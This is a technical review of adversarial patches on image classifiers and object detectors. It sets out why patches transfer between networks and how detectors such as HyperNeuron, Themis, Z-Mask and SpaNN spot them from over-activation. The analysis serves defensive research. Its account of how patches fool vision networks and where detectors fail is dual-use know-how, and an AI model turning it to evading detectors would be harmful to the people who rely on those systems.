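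Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the loss gradient is (3, 4) for network A and (10, 0) for network B. The gradients have lengths 5 and 10, so their cosine is 30/(5 × 10), or 0.6. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an attack made on A changes the pixels by (0.06, 0.08) and raises B's loss by 0.6, while a direct attack on B would raise it by 1.0. An attack made on B changes the pixels by (0.1, 0) and raises A's loss by 0.3, while a direct attack on A would raise it by 0.5. Each transferred attack raises the loss by 60% as much as a direct attack would, because the cosine is the same in both directions. B's loss still rises twice as much as A's, because B is twice as sensitive.

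Demontis and colleagues tested this on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s, and on others that recognise Android malware. Pairs of classifiers with a higher cosine also had a higher ratio of transferred to direct errors, as the formula predicts. But the neural networks they tested were tiny, with two hidden layers of 50 or 200 units, and results at that scale have failed to generalise before. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, recount that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that adversarial noise transfers because it lines up with the networks' weights. The evidence for that proposal came from handwritten digits and very small photographs, and two years later Liu and colleagues found that it did not hold for ImageNet networks.

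Patches raise a further problem because the derivation assumes a small change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, typical adversarial noise alters each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. A patch can alter it by 0.5 or more. Bayer and colleagues found that the colour values in their 280 patches cluster at the two extremes, 0 and 255. The total change is also larger, even though a patch covers only part of the image. Noise at the 8/255 limit over a whole 224 by 224 photograph has a length of about 12, while a 50 by 50 patch that alters each value by 0.5 has a length of about 43.

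Over such distances, the slope at the starting point can be useless. Suppose a filter computes $2p - 0.8$ from the brightness $p$ of one pixel and, as usual, replaces a negative total with zero. At $p = 0.1$ the total is −0.6, so the activation and its slope are both 0. Raising $p$ by 0.03 changes nothing, and the first-order formula predicts that no change to this pixel will have an effect. But setting the pixel to 1 gives an activation of 1.2. A patch switches many filters on and off in this way.

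The formula still holds for each small step of the optimisation. Each step contributes its length times the target's current sensitivity times the cosine between the step and the target's current gradient, and the total rise in the target's loss is the sum of these contributions. The gradient is taken only over the patch's own pixels and averaged over photographs and placements. A test for patches would therefore have to measure the cosine along the whole path from the starting pattern to the finished patch. Measuring it on clean photographs, as Demontis and colleagues did, isn't enough. Even a perfect match wouldn't explain why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients.

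### Shared but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute transfer to the training data. Photographs contain many patterns that help to predict the correct label, some of them too faint for people to notice. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, so two networks trained on similar photographs will pick up many of the same faint patterns. An attack that reverses those patterns will mislead both networks.

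They define a *feature* as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

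Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker can make. A *non-robust*, or fragile, feature is useful but fails the second condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, added faint noise until a trained network classified it as a cat, and labelled the result "cat". They then trained a new network only on such images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network scored 63.3% when they chose the false labels at random. In a harder version, they gave every class one fixed false label, so that the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%, where guessing would give 10%, and it can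 only have learned this from the noise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested transfer by training five architectures on mislabelled images with adversarial noise from a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that noise, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. The correlation rests on only five architectures, and one that learns well in general might also learn well from the noise for other reasons. They also cite a supporting result from Nakkiran, who designed adversarial noise not to transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from it.

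In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) eliminated transfer between two models by giving them different features to rely on. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in 3s and equal signs in 7s. A quadratic model can use that clue by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model cannot. After retraining, small changes still fooled both models, but the changes that fooled one had no effect on the other. So for adversarial examples to transfer between two accurate, easily fooled models, the models must also rely on the same features. It is unclear whether any natural collection of photographs would separate networks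 this cleanly.

The definition extends to patches if $\Delta(x)$ is the set of all images that a patch could produce from $x$. Fragile features can then include patterns that anyone can see, since a patch can overpower those too. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) partly closes this gap by arguing that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. It uses this link to build noise that makes unfamiliar networks give a chosen answer.

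Work on adversarial training also supports this broader view. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that noise made on adversarially trained networks lowered the accuracy of other networks more than noise made on ordinary ones did, both within an architecture and across architectures. If attacks transferred only through fragile features, noise made on networks that had learned to ignore those features should have transferred badly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports strong transfer between adversarially trained networks of different architectures, and weak transfer between two networks of the same architecture when only one is robust. It also warns that strong noise can lower accuracy by spoiling the image, just as a patch can by covering the object. That may inflate some of the accuracy losses, but it would not explain the weak transfer between networks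 of the same architecture.

### Nearby decision boundaries

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class, and the *decision boundary* is where one region meets the next. Separately trained networks may have nearly the same boundaries, so that a change large enough to move an image across one network's boundary would also move it across the other's.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries on handwritten digits. They moved each image in a fixed direction until its classification changed, and compared how far it had to move for each model. For a pair of small neural networks, the source model's boundary was 1.64 units away in the adversarial direction, and the two boundaries were 0.32 units apart on average. When the target model had received adversarial training, the gap widened to 0.63. Their attack moved each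 image by 5 units, well past both boundaries in either case.

Tramèr and colleagues found less overlap between convolutional networks than between fully connected ones. For each image, they counted how many mutually perpendicular changes fooled the source network and how many of those also fooled a second network. On average, 25 of 44 changes transferred between the fully connected networks, and 2 of 15 between the convolutional networks.

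The ImageNet-Patch results show that overshooting isn't all that matters, at least for a chosen class. If it were, a patch should transfer almost always, since it moves the image so far. With 1,000 classes, a large change can move the image out of the correct class's region in both networks but into a different region in each. This would produce the pattern Kumar and Agarwal found, in which networks lost much of their accuracy but seldom gave the attacker's answer. Covering part of the picture would produce it too, so the pattern is only weak support for nearby boundaries.

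### Aiming a patch at features instead of a boundary

If shared features matter more than the exact position of the decision boundary, a patch optimised to imitate a class's features should transfer better than one optimised to cross the boundary into that class. In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of patch on ImageNet networks.

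The usual method, from Brown and colleagues, raises the probability of the chosen class. Labarbarie and colleagues instead looked at the layer just before the final classification, where the network has reduced each image to a list of numbers, its feature vector. They collected the feature vectors of real photographs of the chosen class, and optimised the patch so that patched photographs produced a similar cloud of vectors. To measure how far apart two clouds are, they used the Wasserstein distance. For two sets of $n$ vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$, its square is

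$$W_2^2 = \min_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i - b_{\sigma(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all the ways of pairing one set with the other. With single numbers, pairing {1, 2} with {4, 6} in order gives (9 + 16)/2, or 12.5. The crossed pairing gives (25 + 4)/2, or 14.5, so the squared distance is 12.5. They also tried an older feature method that pulls every patched photograph towards the features of a single example.

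The patches covered 10% to 16% of the image and were placed to one side to avoid hiding the object. The table shows the share of photographs on which other networks predicted the chosen class, averaged over six groups of target networks.

| Source network | Class probability | One feature example | Feature distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets with older training | 10.2% | 4.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50s with newer training | 6.3% | 1.7% | 7.8% |
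| EfficientNet | 15.5% | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 3.4% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| Swin (transformer) | 2.1% | 9.3% | 21.1% |

Matching the feature distribution made a very large difference on the transformers and on ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. It made almost no difference on the older convolutional sources, where aiming at a single feature example did worse than aiming at the class. The claim that features matter more than boundaries therefore has good support for some sources, but little for the convolutional networks that most patch experiments use.

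These figures leave out each patch's success on its own source network, but the ordinary Swin patches seem unlikely to have been weak to begin with. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, ran Brown and colleagues' method directly against two Swin networks, with patches of a similar size, and it succeeded on 99.8% and 97.9% of images. The set-ups differ, but this result shows that ordinary patches can be strong on Swin itself, which suggests that the patches here did fail to transfer.

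The experiment doesn't completely separate features from boundaries either. The feature vector feeds straight into the final classification, so moving it towards the typical vectors of a class also moves it across the source network's boundary. When Labarbarie and colleagues aimed their Swin patches at an earlier layer alone, average success fell from 21.1% to 17.3%. The feature method does avoid relying on the boundary's exact position, and it avoids pushing images into parts of the feature space where no real photograph of the class lies.

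### The patch as a very salient object

Brown and colleagues suggest that a patch works by being more salient than any real object. That would also explain transfer, because the patch might fool other networks for the same reason a large, bright toaster would.

Pictures of real objects fool networks much less often than adversarial patches do. When Labarbarie and colleagues pasted in pictures of real objects from the chosen classes as a control, the networks predicted the chosen class for 1.4% of photographs on average, and for 2.9% in the most susceptible group. The rate was 0.1% with nothing pasted in, so a prominent object does have some effect. But ordinary patches from older ResNets reached 36.6% on the same susceptible group. The optimised pattern must contribute something that a recognisable object lacks, though it could still be an exaggerated version of the object's features.

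Dutta and Zhang tested the idea more directly, using patches they had optimised to be nearly invisible. They used Grad-CAM, which weights a network's last feature maps by their influence on a class's score to highlight the regions that mattered most. In about 70% of their attacked images, the point of highest attention lay outside the patch, although nearly all the attacks worked. A patch can therefore succeed without being the most salient thing in the picture. But they made each of these nearly invisible patches for one image and one known network, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary, conspicuous patch works on an unfamiliar network.

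Salience poorly explains how patches hide people from object detectors, because a detector can report the patch and the person side by side. When Huang and colleagues raised the IoU minimum from 0.1 to 0.7, their pattern's success rate on YOLOv2 rose only from 89.7% to 91.8%. If the pattern had mainly shifted the boxes, many more detections would have failed the stricter minimum. They conclude that the pattern suppresses the features the network uses to recognise a person. The over-activation that some patches cause is therefore one of several ways a patch may make a network fail.

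### Architecture, output heads or training data?

Huang and colleagues attribute the drop in transfer between YOLO and other types of network to differences in the *detection head*, the part of the network that outputs boxes and labels, and in the training objective. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the head while keeping the rest of the network fixed, and YOLO networks have more in common than their heads.

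The head also affects how an attacker makes the patch, which complicates comparisons between source networks. Bayer and colleagues lowered the highest class score for most of their object detectors, but YOLOv10 has two sets of outputs, so for that group they lowered the sum of the highest score from each. Its patches were among the best, possibly because of the different loss. However, YOLOv9's patches did about as well, and the loss can't explain why they did better than those from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, which were among the worst, because YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR all used the same loss.

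All 28 of those object detectors were also trained on the same photographs, the COCO collection. This may have raised transfer throughout the matrix, but the experiment could not measure that effect. Bayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Staff and colleagues, who attacked object detectors trained on different sets of images and found that attacks transferred better when the two training sets overlapped more.

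For classifiers, the results from Labarbarie and colleagues partly separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Ordinary patches made on two older ResNets succeeded 36.6% of the time on a group of older networks, most of which were not ResNets but DenseNets, VGG-19 and Inception v3. The same patches succeeded only 9.6% of the time on two ResNet-50s with newer training. If shared architecture mattered most, the second rate should have been higher. Patches made on the newer ResNet-50s also succeeded 9.6% of the time on that pair, so the newer training seems to have made these networks harder to fool in general. The two had different kinds of newer training, so this last result doesn't show what happens when source and target share the same procedure.

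Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) separate the factors behind transfer most cleanly, in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from fakes, using every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. Three of the architectures were convolutional and three were transformers. They made adversarial noise using each classifier and tried it on all the others, which gave 3,540 pairs for each of two attacks. To measure the effect of one factor, they compared pairs that matched on it with pairs that didn't, holding the other relevant factors fixed.

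Attacks transferred significantly better between networks that shared the exact architecture, the broader type of architecture, the pretraining or the training data, but which factor had the largest effect depended on the attack. With AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, a shared architecture had the largest effect, adding 22.3 percentage points to the success rate. With an attack that averaged over small random rotations, shifts and changes of size, the largest effects came from shared pretraining, which added 21.3 points, and shared training data, which added 19.0.

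Patch optimisation also averages over random transformations, so it resembles the second attack more closely. This suggests that training history matters at least as much as architecture for patches. That is only a conjecture, because the two attacks also differ in other ways, and Mamede and colleagues used faint noise on a two-class task. Nobody seems to have used the same experimental design to test patches on convolutional object detectors.

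Their results also show that attacks can transfer without a close match. For each fake image, they picked the most successful attack from the sources that had neither the target's architecture nor its full set of training fakes. At least one attack worked on 64.5% of the images, averaged over the targets. Choosing the best of many attempts after the fact inflates this figure, and some sources still shared the target's pretraining. But an attacker with several sources can evidently make up for a poor match.

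A general score for how alike two networks are would be more convenient than a list of shared factors. Klause and Bunzel tried centred kernel alignment, which compares which images two networks represent as similar. Across a large set of convolutional ImageNet networks, the scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with the early layers most alike and the middle layers least. For some attacks, a model trained on these scores predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel don't claim the method generalises.

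### Source size and asymmetry

The explanations lead to different predictions about how the size of the source network affects transfer. Demontis and colleagues argue that simpler models make better sources because their loss changes smoothly and depends less on the particular training examples. An attack on a complicated model can end up exploiting a quirk that no other model has. Their experiments with noise support this, but Bayer and colleagues found that larger object detectors usually produced better patches than smaller ones from the same group.

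The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Demontis and colleagues mostly varied how strongly training penalised complicated solutions, and they warn against comparing complexity across different learning methods. A larger YOLO network's loss isn't necessarily less smooth. The shared-features explanation fits Bayer and colleagues' result more naturally if larger networks learn more of the features that other networks use, but nobody has checked whether they do. Adversarially trained source networks fit both explanations, because adversarial training makes the loss smoother and also changes which features a network learns.

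The asymmetry in transfer is harder to explain. With the ordinary method, Labarbarie and colleagues' patches from EfficientNet succeeded on older convolutional networks 37.3% of the time, while patches from the older ResNets succeeded on EfficientNets only 5.5% of the time. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so under the alignment formula the whole difference must come from the targets' sensitivity. Sensitivity probably explains part of it, because older networks were easy targets for most convolutional sources. But EfficientNets weren't hard to fool in general, as patches from their own group succeeded on them 29.9% of the time. The shared-features account allows for a one-way effect. If EfficientNets use most of the features that older networks use, plus others of their own, a patch that disturbs the common features could defeat the older network but leave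 EfficientNet with enough other features to classify the image correctly. This explanation fits the results, but it was devised after they were known.

Architecture type doesn't predict the direction in which patches transfer better. Huang and colleagues found that patches made on D-DETR fooled YOLO networks more than YOLO patches fooled D-DETR, but Bayer and colleagues found the reverse with RT-DETR, which also uses a transformer. Patches from most YOLO groups damaged RT-DETR's detection more than patches made on RT-DETR itself did.

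That last result also contradicts the first-order formula, which implies that a transferred attack can't beat a direct one because the cosine never exceeds 1. The formula assumes that the attacker finds the best possible change. In practice, optimisation on a network with an irregular loss can stall at a mediocre patch, while optimisation on a smoother source network can produce a better one. Demontis and colleagues give this explanation for similar cases in their experiments, where the attacker tampered with training data instead of test images. It would explain the results for both RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS, though Bayer and colleagues didn't measure how smooth either network's loss is.

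An explanation that predicts average transfer rates well may still not predict whether a particular patch will transfer. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen network. A defender therefore can't assume a patch will fail just because it was made on a very different network.

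## What trace does a patch leave inside a network, and how is it scored?

A defender who can't count on a patch to fail can look for signs of it inside the network. Most such methods measure over-activation, and researchers have mainly tested them on patches made for the network being protected. That should be the easiest case, because the attacker has tuned the patch to that network's filters.

### Why a patch causes large activations in one place

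A patch covers a small part of the image but has to outweigh the rest of it. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid of positions. The network averages each feature map over those 49 positions, then computes the class scores as weighted sums of the averages, so every position counts equally. An ImageNet-Patch pattern, at about 5% of the area, covers between two and three positions. If it controls two of them, and each of the other 47 adds one point more to "dog" than to "toaster", the two patched positions must add over 47 points more to "toaster" than to "dog" for "toaster" to score higher, an average of more than 23.5 each. In practice the attacker's task is easier, because each activation in this layer depends on a large part of the image, so the patch also affects the positions around it.

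Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reason that a patch meant to work on many images must produce hidden activations large enough to change the output on all of them. In one of their examples, a patch made ResNet-50 classify a great white shark as brain coral. The average and spread of the activations in selected feature maps were noticeably larger than those for the clean photograph.

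Neither argument implies that the activations must be large from the start, since later layers could amplify a modest signal. Han, Hu and colleagues, who developed Themis, believe that they must be (*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, 2022). To test this, they took 12,000 images from FLIC, a collection of film stills, and for each one found the 200 neurons (positions in a feature map) that activated most strongly in the network's first layer. In patched images, these neurons formed a single cluster 86% of the time and at most two 97% of the time. In about 80% of clean images, they formed more than three.

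Much of this first-layer pattern may simply reflect contrast. Edge-detecting filters activate most strongly where black meets white, and Bayer and colleagues found that optimised patches are full of extreme colours. In their work on Z-Mask, Rossolini and colleagues saw that even a patch of random noise caused strong over-activation in shallow layers, but this did not carry through to the deep layers. Over-activation from adversarial patches did, and it was larger for patches that did more damage. They show this with heatmaps of example images from two networks, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, it suggests that a first-layer trace mostly reveals an unusual-looking region, while a deep-layer trace is more closely tied to the harm a patch does.

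How far the trace spreads also depends on the network. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) compares two object detectors that use pairs of cameras to locate objects in three dimensions. In Stereo R-CNN, the area the patch activated grew from layer to layer and filled almost the whole cropped image after an early pooling layer. It did not spread this way in DSGN, which was also harder to fool. The paper attributes this to one module in DSGN's architecture, but the two networks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

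The argument that a patch must outweigh the rest of the image is weaker for patches that hide people. An object detector doesn't average its evidence over the whole image, so a patch on someone's chest only has to overcome the evidence near it. If it does this by suppressing the features of a person, as Huang and colleagues concluded about their pattern, a method that looks only for unusually high values could miss it.

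### HyperNeuron: comparing each channel with clean images

HyperNeuron, the 2021 method from Co and colleagues, measures how unusual a layer's activations are. The defender picks a layer and reduces each of its *channels* (the feature map that one filter produces) to one number, either the mean or the standard deviation of its activations. This discards the activations' positions but can shrink the data for 100 images in one layer from 22 gigabytes to 0.6 megabytes.

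The defender then runs clean images through the network and records the average $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each channel's summary. For a new image $x$ with summary $A_c(x)$, the *z-score* gives the distance from the clean average in standard deviations:

$$z_c(x) = \frac{A_c(x) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The anomaly score is the average of the highest z-scores, with the defender choosing what percentage of the channels to include.

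Suppose a channel has only four positions, with activations 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 2.4 on a new image. Their mean is 0.8. If the channel's mean over clean images averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the z-score is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.1, or 3. With three more channels, the calculation might look like this:

| Channel | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | New image | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
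| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −1.0 |

If the score uses the top half of the channels, it is the average of 5.0 and 3.0, which is 4.0. Channel C has the smallest raw value of the four but contributes most because it hardly varies on clean images. Averaging all four channels would give 1.9, because the unaffected channels dilute the signal.

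The choice of summary statistic matters for patches because the standard deviation can show a peak in one place that the mean would miss. Channel A's four activations have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.93. A channel with 0.8 at every position would have the same mean but a standard deviation of zero. HyperNeuron doesn't record where the peak is.

Co and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, taking the clean baseline from 50,000 ImageNet training photographs. Ten other random sets of photographs gave much the same results. The best setting for faint noise over the whole image was the mean in a block halfway through the network, while for patches it was the standard deviation in the last block. Co and colleagues suggest that a patch has to exploit high-level features because it must keep working when it is moved, rotated and resized.

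Choosing the wrong layer can make HyperNeuron almost useless. With no defence, Co and colleagues' patches made ResNet-50 give a wrong answer on 88.7% of photographs. With the last-block setting and a false-positive rate of 5%, only 11.4% of patched photographs produced a wrong answer without an alarm, compared with 86.6% with the setting that worked best for noise. These results may slightly overstate HyperNeuron's performance, because the researchers chose the last block using patches of the same kind as those in the test.

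Detection also depends on patch size. For patches optimised on ResNet-50 itself for three classes ("toaster", "jigsaw puzzle" and "chocolate sauce"), the AUC was above 0.9 whenever the patch covered at least 8% of the image, and about 0.8 or more at 4%. The ImageNet-Patch patterns cover 5%, so they would fall near the weak end of that range. In a test with a much larger "toaster" patch, two HyperNeuron settings used together had a true-positive rate of 94.9% at a false-positive rate of 5.02%. SentiNet, an older method, had a reported true-positive rate of 98.5% at a false-positive rate of 4.8% on a different network, but it took about two seconds for a batch of images, while HyperNeuron added 0.055 seconds for a batch of 64.

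HyperNeuron still has to find the most extreme channels in every image. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) sought a faster method for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, pedestrian, sky and so on. Their Fast Patch Detection Algorithm (FPDA) compresses the features, selects the over-activated ones with a cut-off computed in advance, and uses their sum as the anomaly score. They report similar performance to HyperNeuron with much less delay. FPDA has two thresholds to set, the saliency cut-off that selects features and the alarm threshold applied to the anomaly score.

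### Themis: covering the suspicious region

HyperNeuron and FPDA can detect that an image contains a patch but can't locate it. Han and colleagues wanted to find the patch and remove its effect, so Themis keeps position information.

Themis starts with the first layer's feature map and marks a neuron as important if its activation exceeds 0.75 times the largest one. It then slides a window the size of the largest expected patch across the map, one position at a time. A window becomes a candidate if more than 85% of its neurons are important. Themis treats candidate windows that overlap by more than 30% as one.

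The steps so far only identify dense, strongly activated regions, which a clean photograph may also contain. Themis therefore covers each candidate region of the image in turn and runs the network again. For example, a photograph of a banana might have two candidates, a lamp and a patch, and be classified as "toaster". The network still predicts "toaster" when the lamp is covered, but predicts "banana" when the patch is covered. The one prediction that differs identifies the patch and is also the corrected output. If there is only one candidate, Themis compares the predictions before and after covering it. If covering changes nothing, or several predictions differ, Themis treats the image as clean.

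The test works because the network's output on a clean image depends much less on any one small region. When Han and colleagues covered the region containing the most important neurons, the network's detection rate for patched objects rose from 17.9% to 72.8%. After the same step, the network detected 97.4% of clean objects.

The main results measure how well Themis repairs the output. On ImageNet photographs, patches cut the share of correctly recognised objects to 14.0%, and Themis raised it to 85.8%. On COCO, Themis raised the share from 22.8% to 91.4%, although the regions it picked out covered on average only half of the true patch area, compared with 88% on ImageNet. A rough location seems to be enough to repair the output, perhaps because an attacker needs most of the patch to be visible. In video of people wearing adversarial T-shirts, Themis raised YOLOv2's detection rate from 4.4%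 to over 93.8%.

These rates don't show how often Themis raises a false alarm. In a later comparison on single patches that had fooled the network, Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that Themis judged 87.9% of images correctly on INRIA and 95.0% on CIFAR-10, where half the images were clean. They used the settings that worked best in each test, so a defender who has to choose settings in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

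Themis requires an estimate of the patch size. The comparisons in *Saliuitl* used the true size. When Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg halved the estimate, the share of attacked ImageNet photographs that Themis repaired fell from 92.9% to 86.6%.

It also assumes there is only one patch. If two patches both push the network towards "toaster", covering one leaves the other in place, so the answer may not change.

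### Z-Mask: pooling over space and combining depths

Z-Mask, from 2022, compares activations with those from clean images, as HyperNeuron does, and takes location into account, as Themis does. Rossolini and colleagues compute a z-score for every neuron, using its channel's mean and standard deviation over 500 clean images. They then average the z-scores over neighbouring positions, because a single extreme neuron is weak evidence of a patch.

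In the row of z-scores 0, 9, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 0, the largest value is the isolated 9. Replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours reduces the 9 to 3 but leaves the middle 4 unchanged, so the contiguous block now stands out more than the spike.

Z-Mask does this several times, with large windows first and small ones later. The large windows find the general area, and the small ones sharpen its outline. Write $P_i(z)$ for the z-scores averaged with the $i$-th window. Starting from $a_0 = 1$ everywhere, each stage computes

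$$a_i = P_i(z) \odot \frac{a_{i-1}}{\lVert a_{i-1}\rVert_\infty}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two maps position by position, and the denominator is the largest absolute value in the previous map. A position keeps a high value only if it stands out at every scale. Z-Mask then averages the absolute values over the channels to get a heatmap for the layer. Taking absolute values means that unusually low activations count as well as high ones, unlike in HyperNeuron.

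Next it merges heatmaps from several layers into a shallow heatmap and a deep one, keeping the largest value at each position. The shallow heatmap locates regions precisely but also highlights harmless ones. The deep heatmap separates adversarial regions from harmless ones better, but its outlines are blurred. Two small trained functions, with eight parameters in all, combine the heatmaps into a mask with values between 0 and 1. The anomaly score is

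$$d = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, s_j\, h_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

where $m_j$, $s_j$ and $h_j$ are the values of the mask, the shallow heatmap and the deep heatmap at position $j$. In other words, it is the average product of shallow and deep over-activation inside the mask. After an alarm, Z-Mask blacks out the masked pixels.

The deep heatmap also uses shallow layers, according to the supplement to the Z-Mask paper. Rossolini and colleagues included them so that Z-Mask could find patches that cause no harm but strongly activate the early layers. Because merging keeps the largest value, a harmless region that strongly activates those layers can score highly in both heatmaps.

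Z-Mask was tested on three object detectors (Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD) with COCO photographs, and on three segmentation networks with Cityscapes street scenes. The patches were optimised on the networks under test. Z-Mask, HyperNeuron and FPDA all separated patched images from clean ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 for every patch. This included the smallest patches, which covered only about 2% of the image on Cityscapes and barely harmed RetinaNet on COCO, where its mAP fell from 0.359 to 0.335.

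A test on which every method gets full marks can't show which is best. Photographs of printed patches were harder. APRICOT is a collection of more than 1,000 such photographs, and Rossolini and colleagues used it with 1,000 clean COCO images:

| Method | AUC with Faster R-CNN | AUC with RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Mask | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| HyperNeuron | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| FPDA | 0.960 | 0.953 |

The differences are small, and the test has two weaknesses. The patched and clean photographs come from different collections, so a method could gain by detecting something other than the patches. Also, each APRICOT patch targets one of three object detectors, so many of the patches were made for a network other than the one under test.

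Z-Mask is more clearly an advance in repairing the network's output. A medium-sized patch lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.357 to 0.140, and Z-Mask brought it back to 0.302. A random patch of the largest size, which only blocks part of the picture, lowered the undefended network's mAP to 0.308. So Z-Mask removed most of the adversarial effect, though it couldn't restore what the patch had covered.

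### SpaNN: sweeping the saliency threshold

Themis uses a single cut-off to decide which neurons are important. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that the number of important neurons separates clean from patched images at some cut-offs but not at others, and that an attacker could exploit the cut-offs where it doesn't. SpaNN therefore uses 20 cut-offs.

Suppose a clean image and a patched one each have 20 important neurons, meaning neurons at or above a cut-off of 0.5 times the image's largest activation. Counting neurons at that cut-off can't distinguish the two images. At a cut-off of 0.2, the clean image has 60 important neurons and the patched one has 30. At 0.8, they have 5 and 18. This is the pattern to expect if the patch sets the largest activation, because most of the background then falls below even a low cut-off, while the patch's own neurons stay above it until the cut-off is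 high.

SpaNN starts by summing the first layer's channels into one feature map. At each cut-off, it sets the neurons below to 0 and the rest to 1. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups important neurons that are next to each other and discards stray ones. SpaNN records four numbers:

- the number of important neurons
- the number of clusters
- the average distance between neurons in the same cluster, averaged over the clusters
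- the standard deviation of that average distance between clusters

Computing these four measures at each of 20 cut-offs gives four 20-point curves. SpaNN rescales each curve to lie between −1 and 1, so that only its shape matters. A small convolutional network takes the curves as input and outputs the anomaly score.

That network has to learn from examples of attacks, but it doesn't need many. For INRIA, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it on 123 photographs and their patched versions. They used only single patches in training, then tested with several:

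| Test images | Network | SpaNN | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch | YOLOv2 | 90.2% | 87.9% |
| INRIA, two patches | YOLOv2 | 95.1% | 92.6% |
| Pascal VOC, one patch | YOLOv2 | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet, one patch | ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, four patches | ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, one patch | ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, four patches | ResNet-50 | 99.8% | 69.2% |

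The figures are the share of images judged correctly, for patches that had fooled the network. Pascal VOC is another collection of everyday photographs.

SpaNN's clearest advantage is with several patches on a classifier, where Themis does little better than guessing on ImageNet. Themis remained effective with two patches on INRIA. Each of those patches was half the size of the single patch, so covering one may often have been enough for the detector to find the person again.

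The lead on INRIA with one patch is too small to mean much. The supplement to *Saliuitl*, a follow-up from the same researchers, reports that the single patch fooled YOLOv2 on 22.9% of the 288 test photographs, or 66, which makes 132 images with their clean versions. If the SpaNN test used the same images, 90.2% and 87.9% correspond to 119 and 116 correct judgements, a difference of three images.

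The two kinds of test also differ in how closely the patch was matched to the network. For the classifiers, the researchers optimised a new patch on ResNet-50 for every photograph. For YOLOv2, they used a published, natural-looking patch that they hadn't used in training. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are therefore better evidence about patches optimised on the network itself, while the YOLOv2 results are more informative about unfamiliar ones.

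On Pascal VOC, SpaNN judged 95.7% of images correctly when tested on the published patch it had trained on, and about 85% with the natural-looking one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version on clean images alone, using random numbers in place of the curves of attacked images. On ImageNet, this version scored 93.8%, against 96.6% for the normal one. On Pascal VOC, it scored 84.2% with the patch that the normal version had trained on, and 71.7% with the natural-looking one. The curves evidently contain information about patches in general, but much of SpaNN's accuracy on Pascal VOC comes from training on attacked images.

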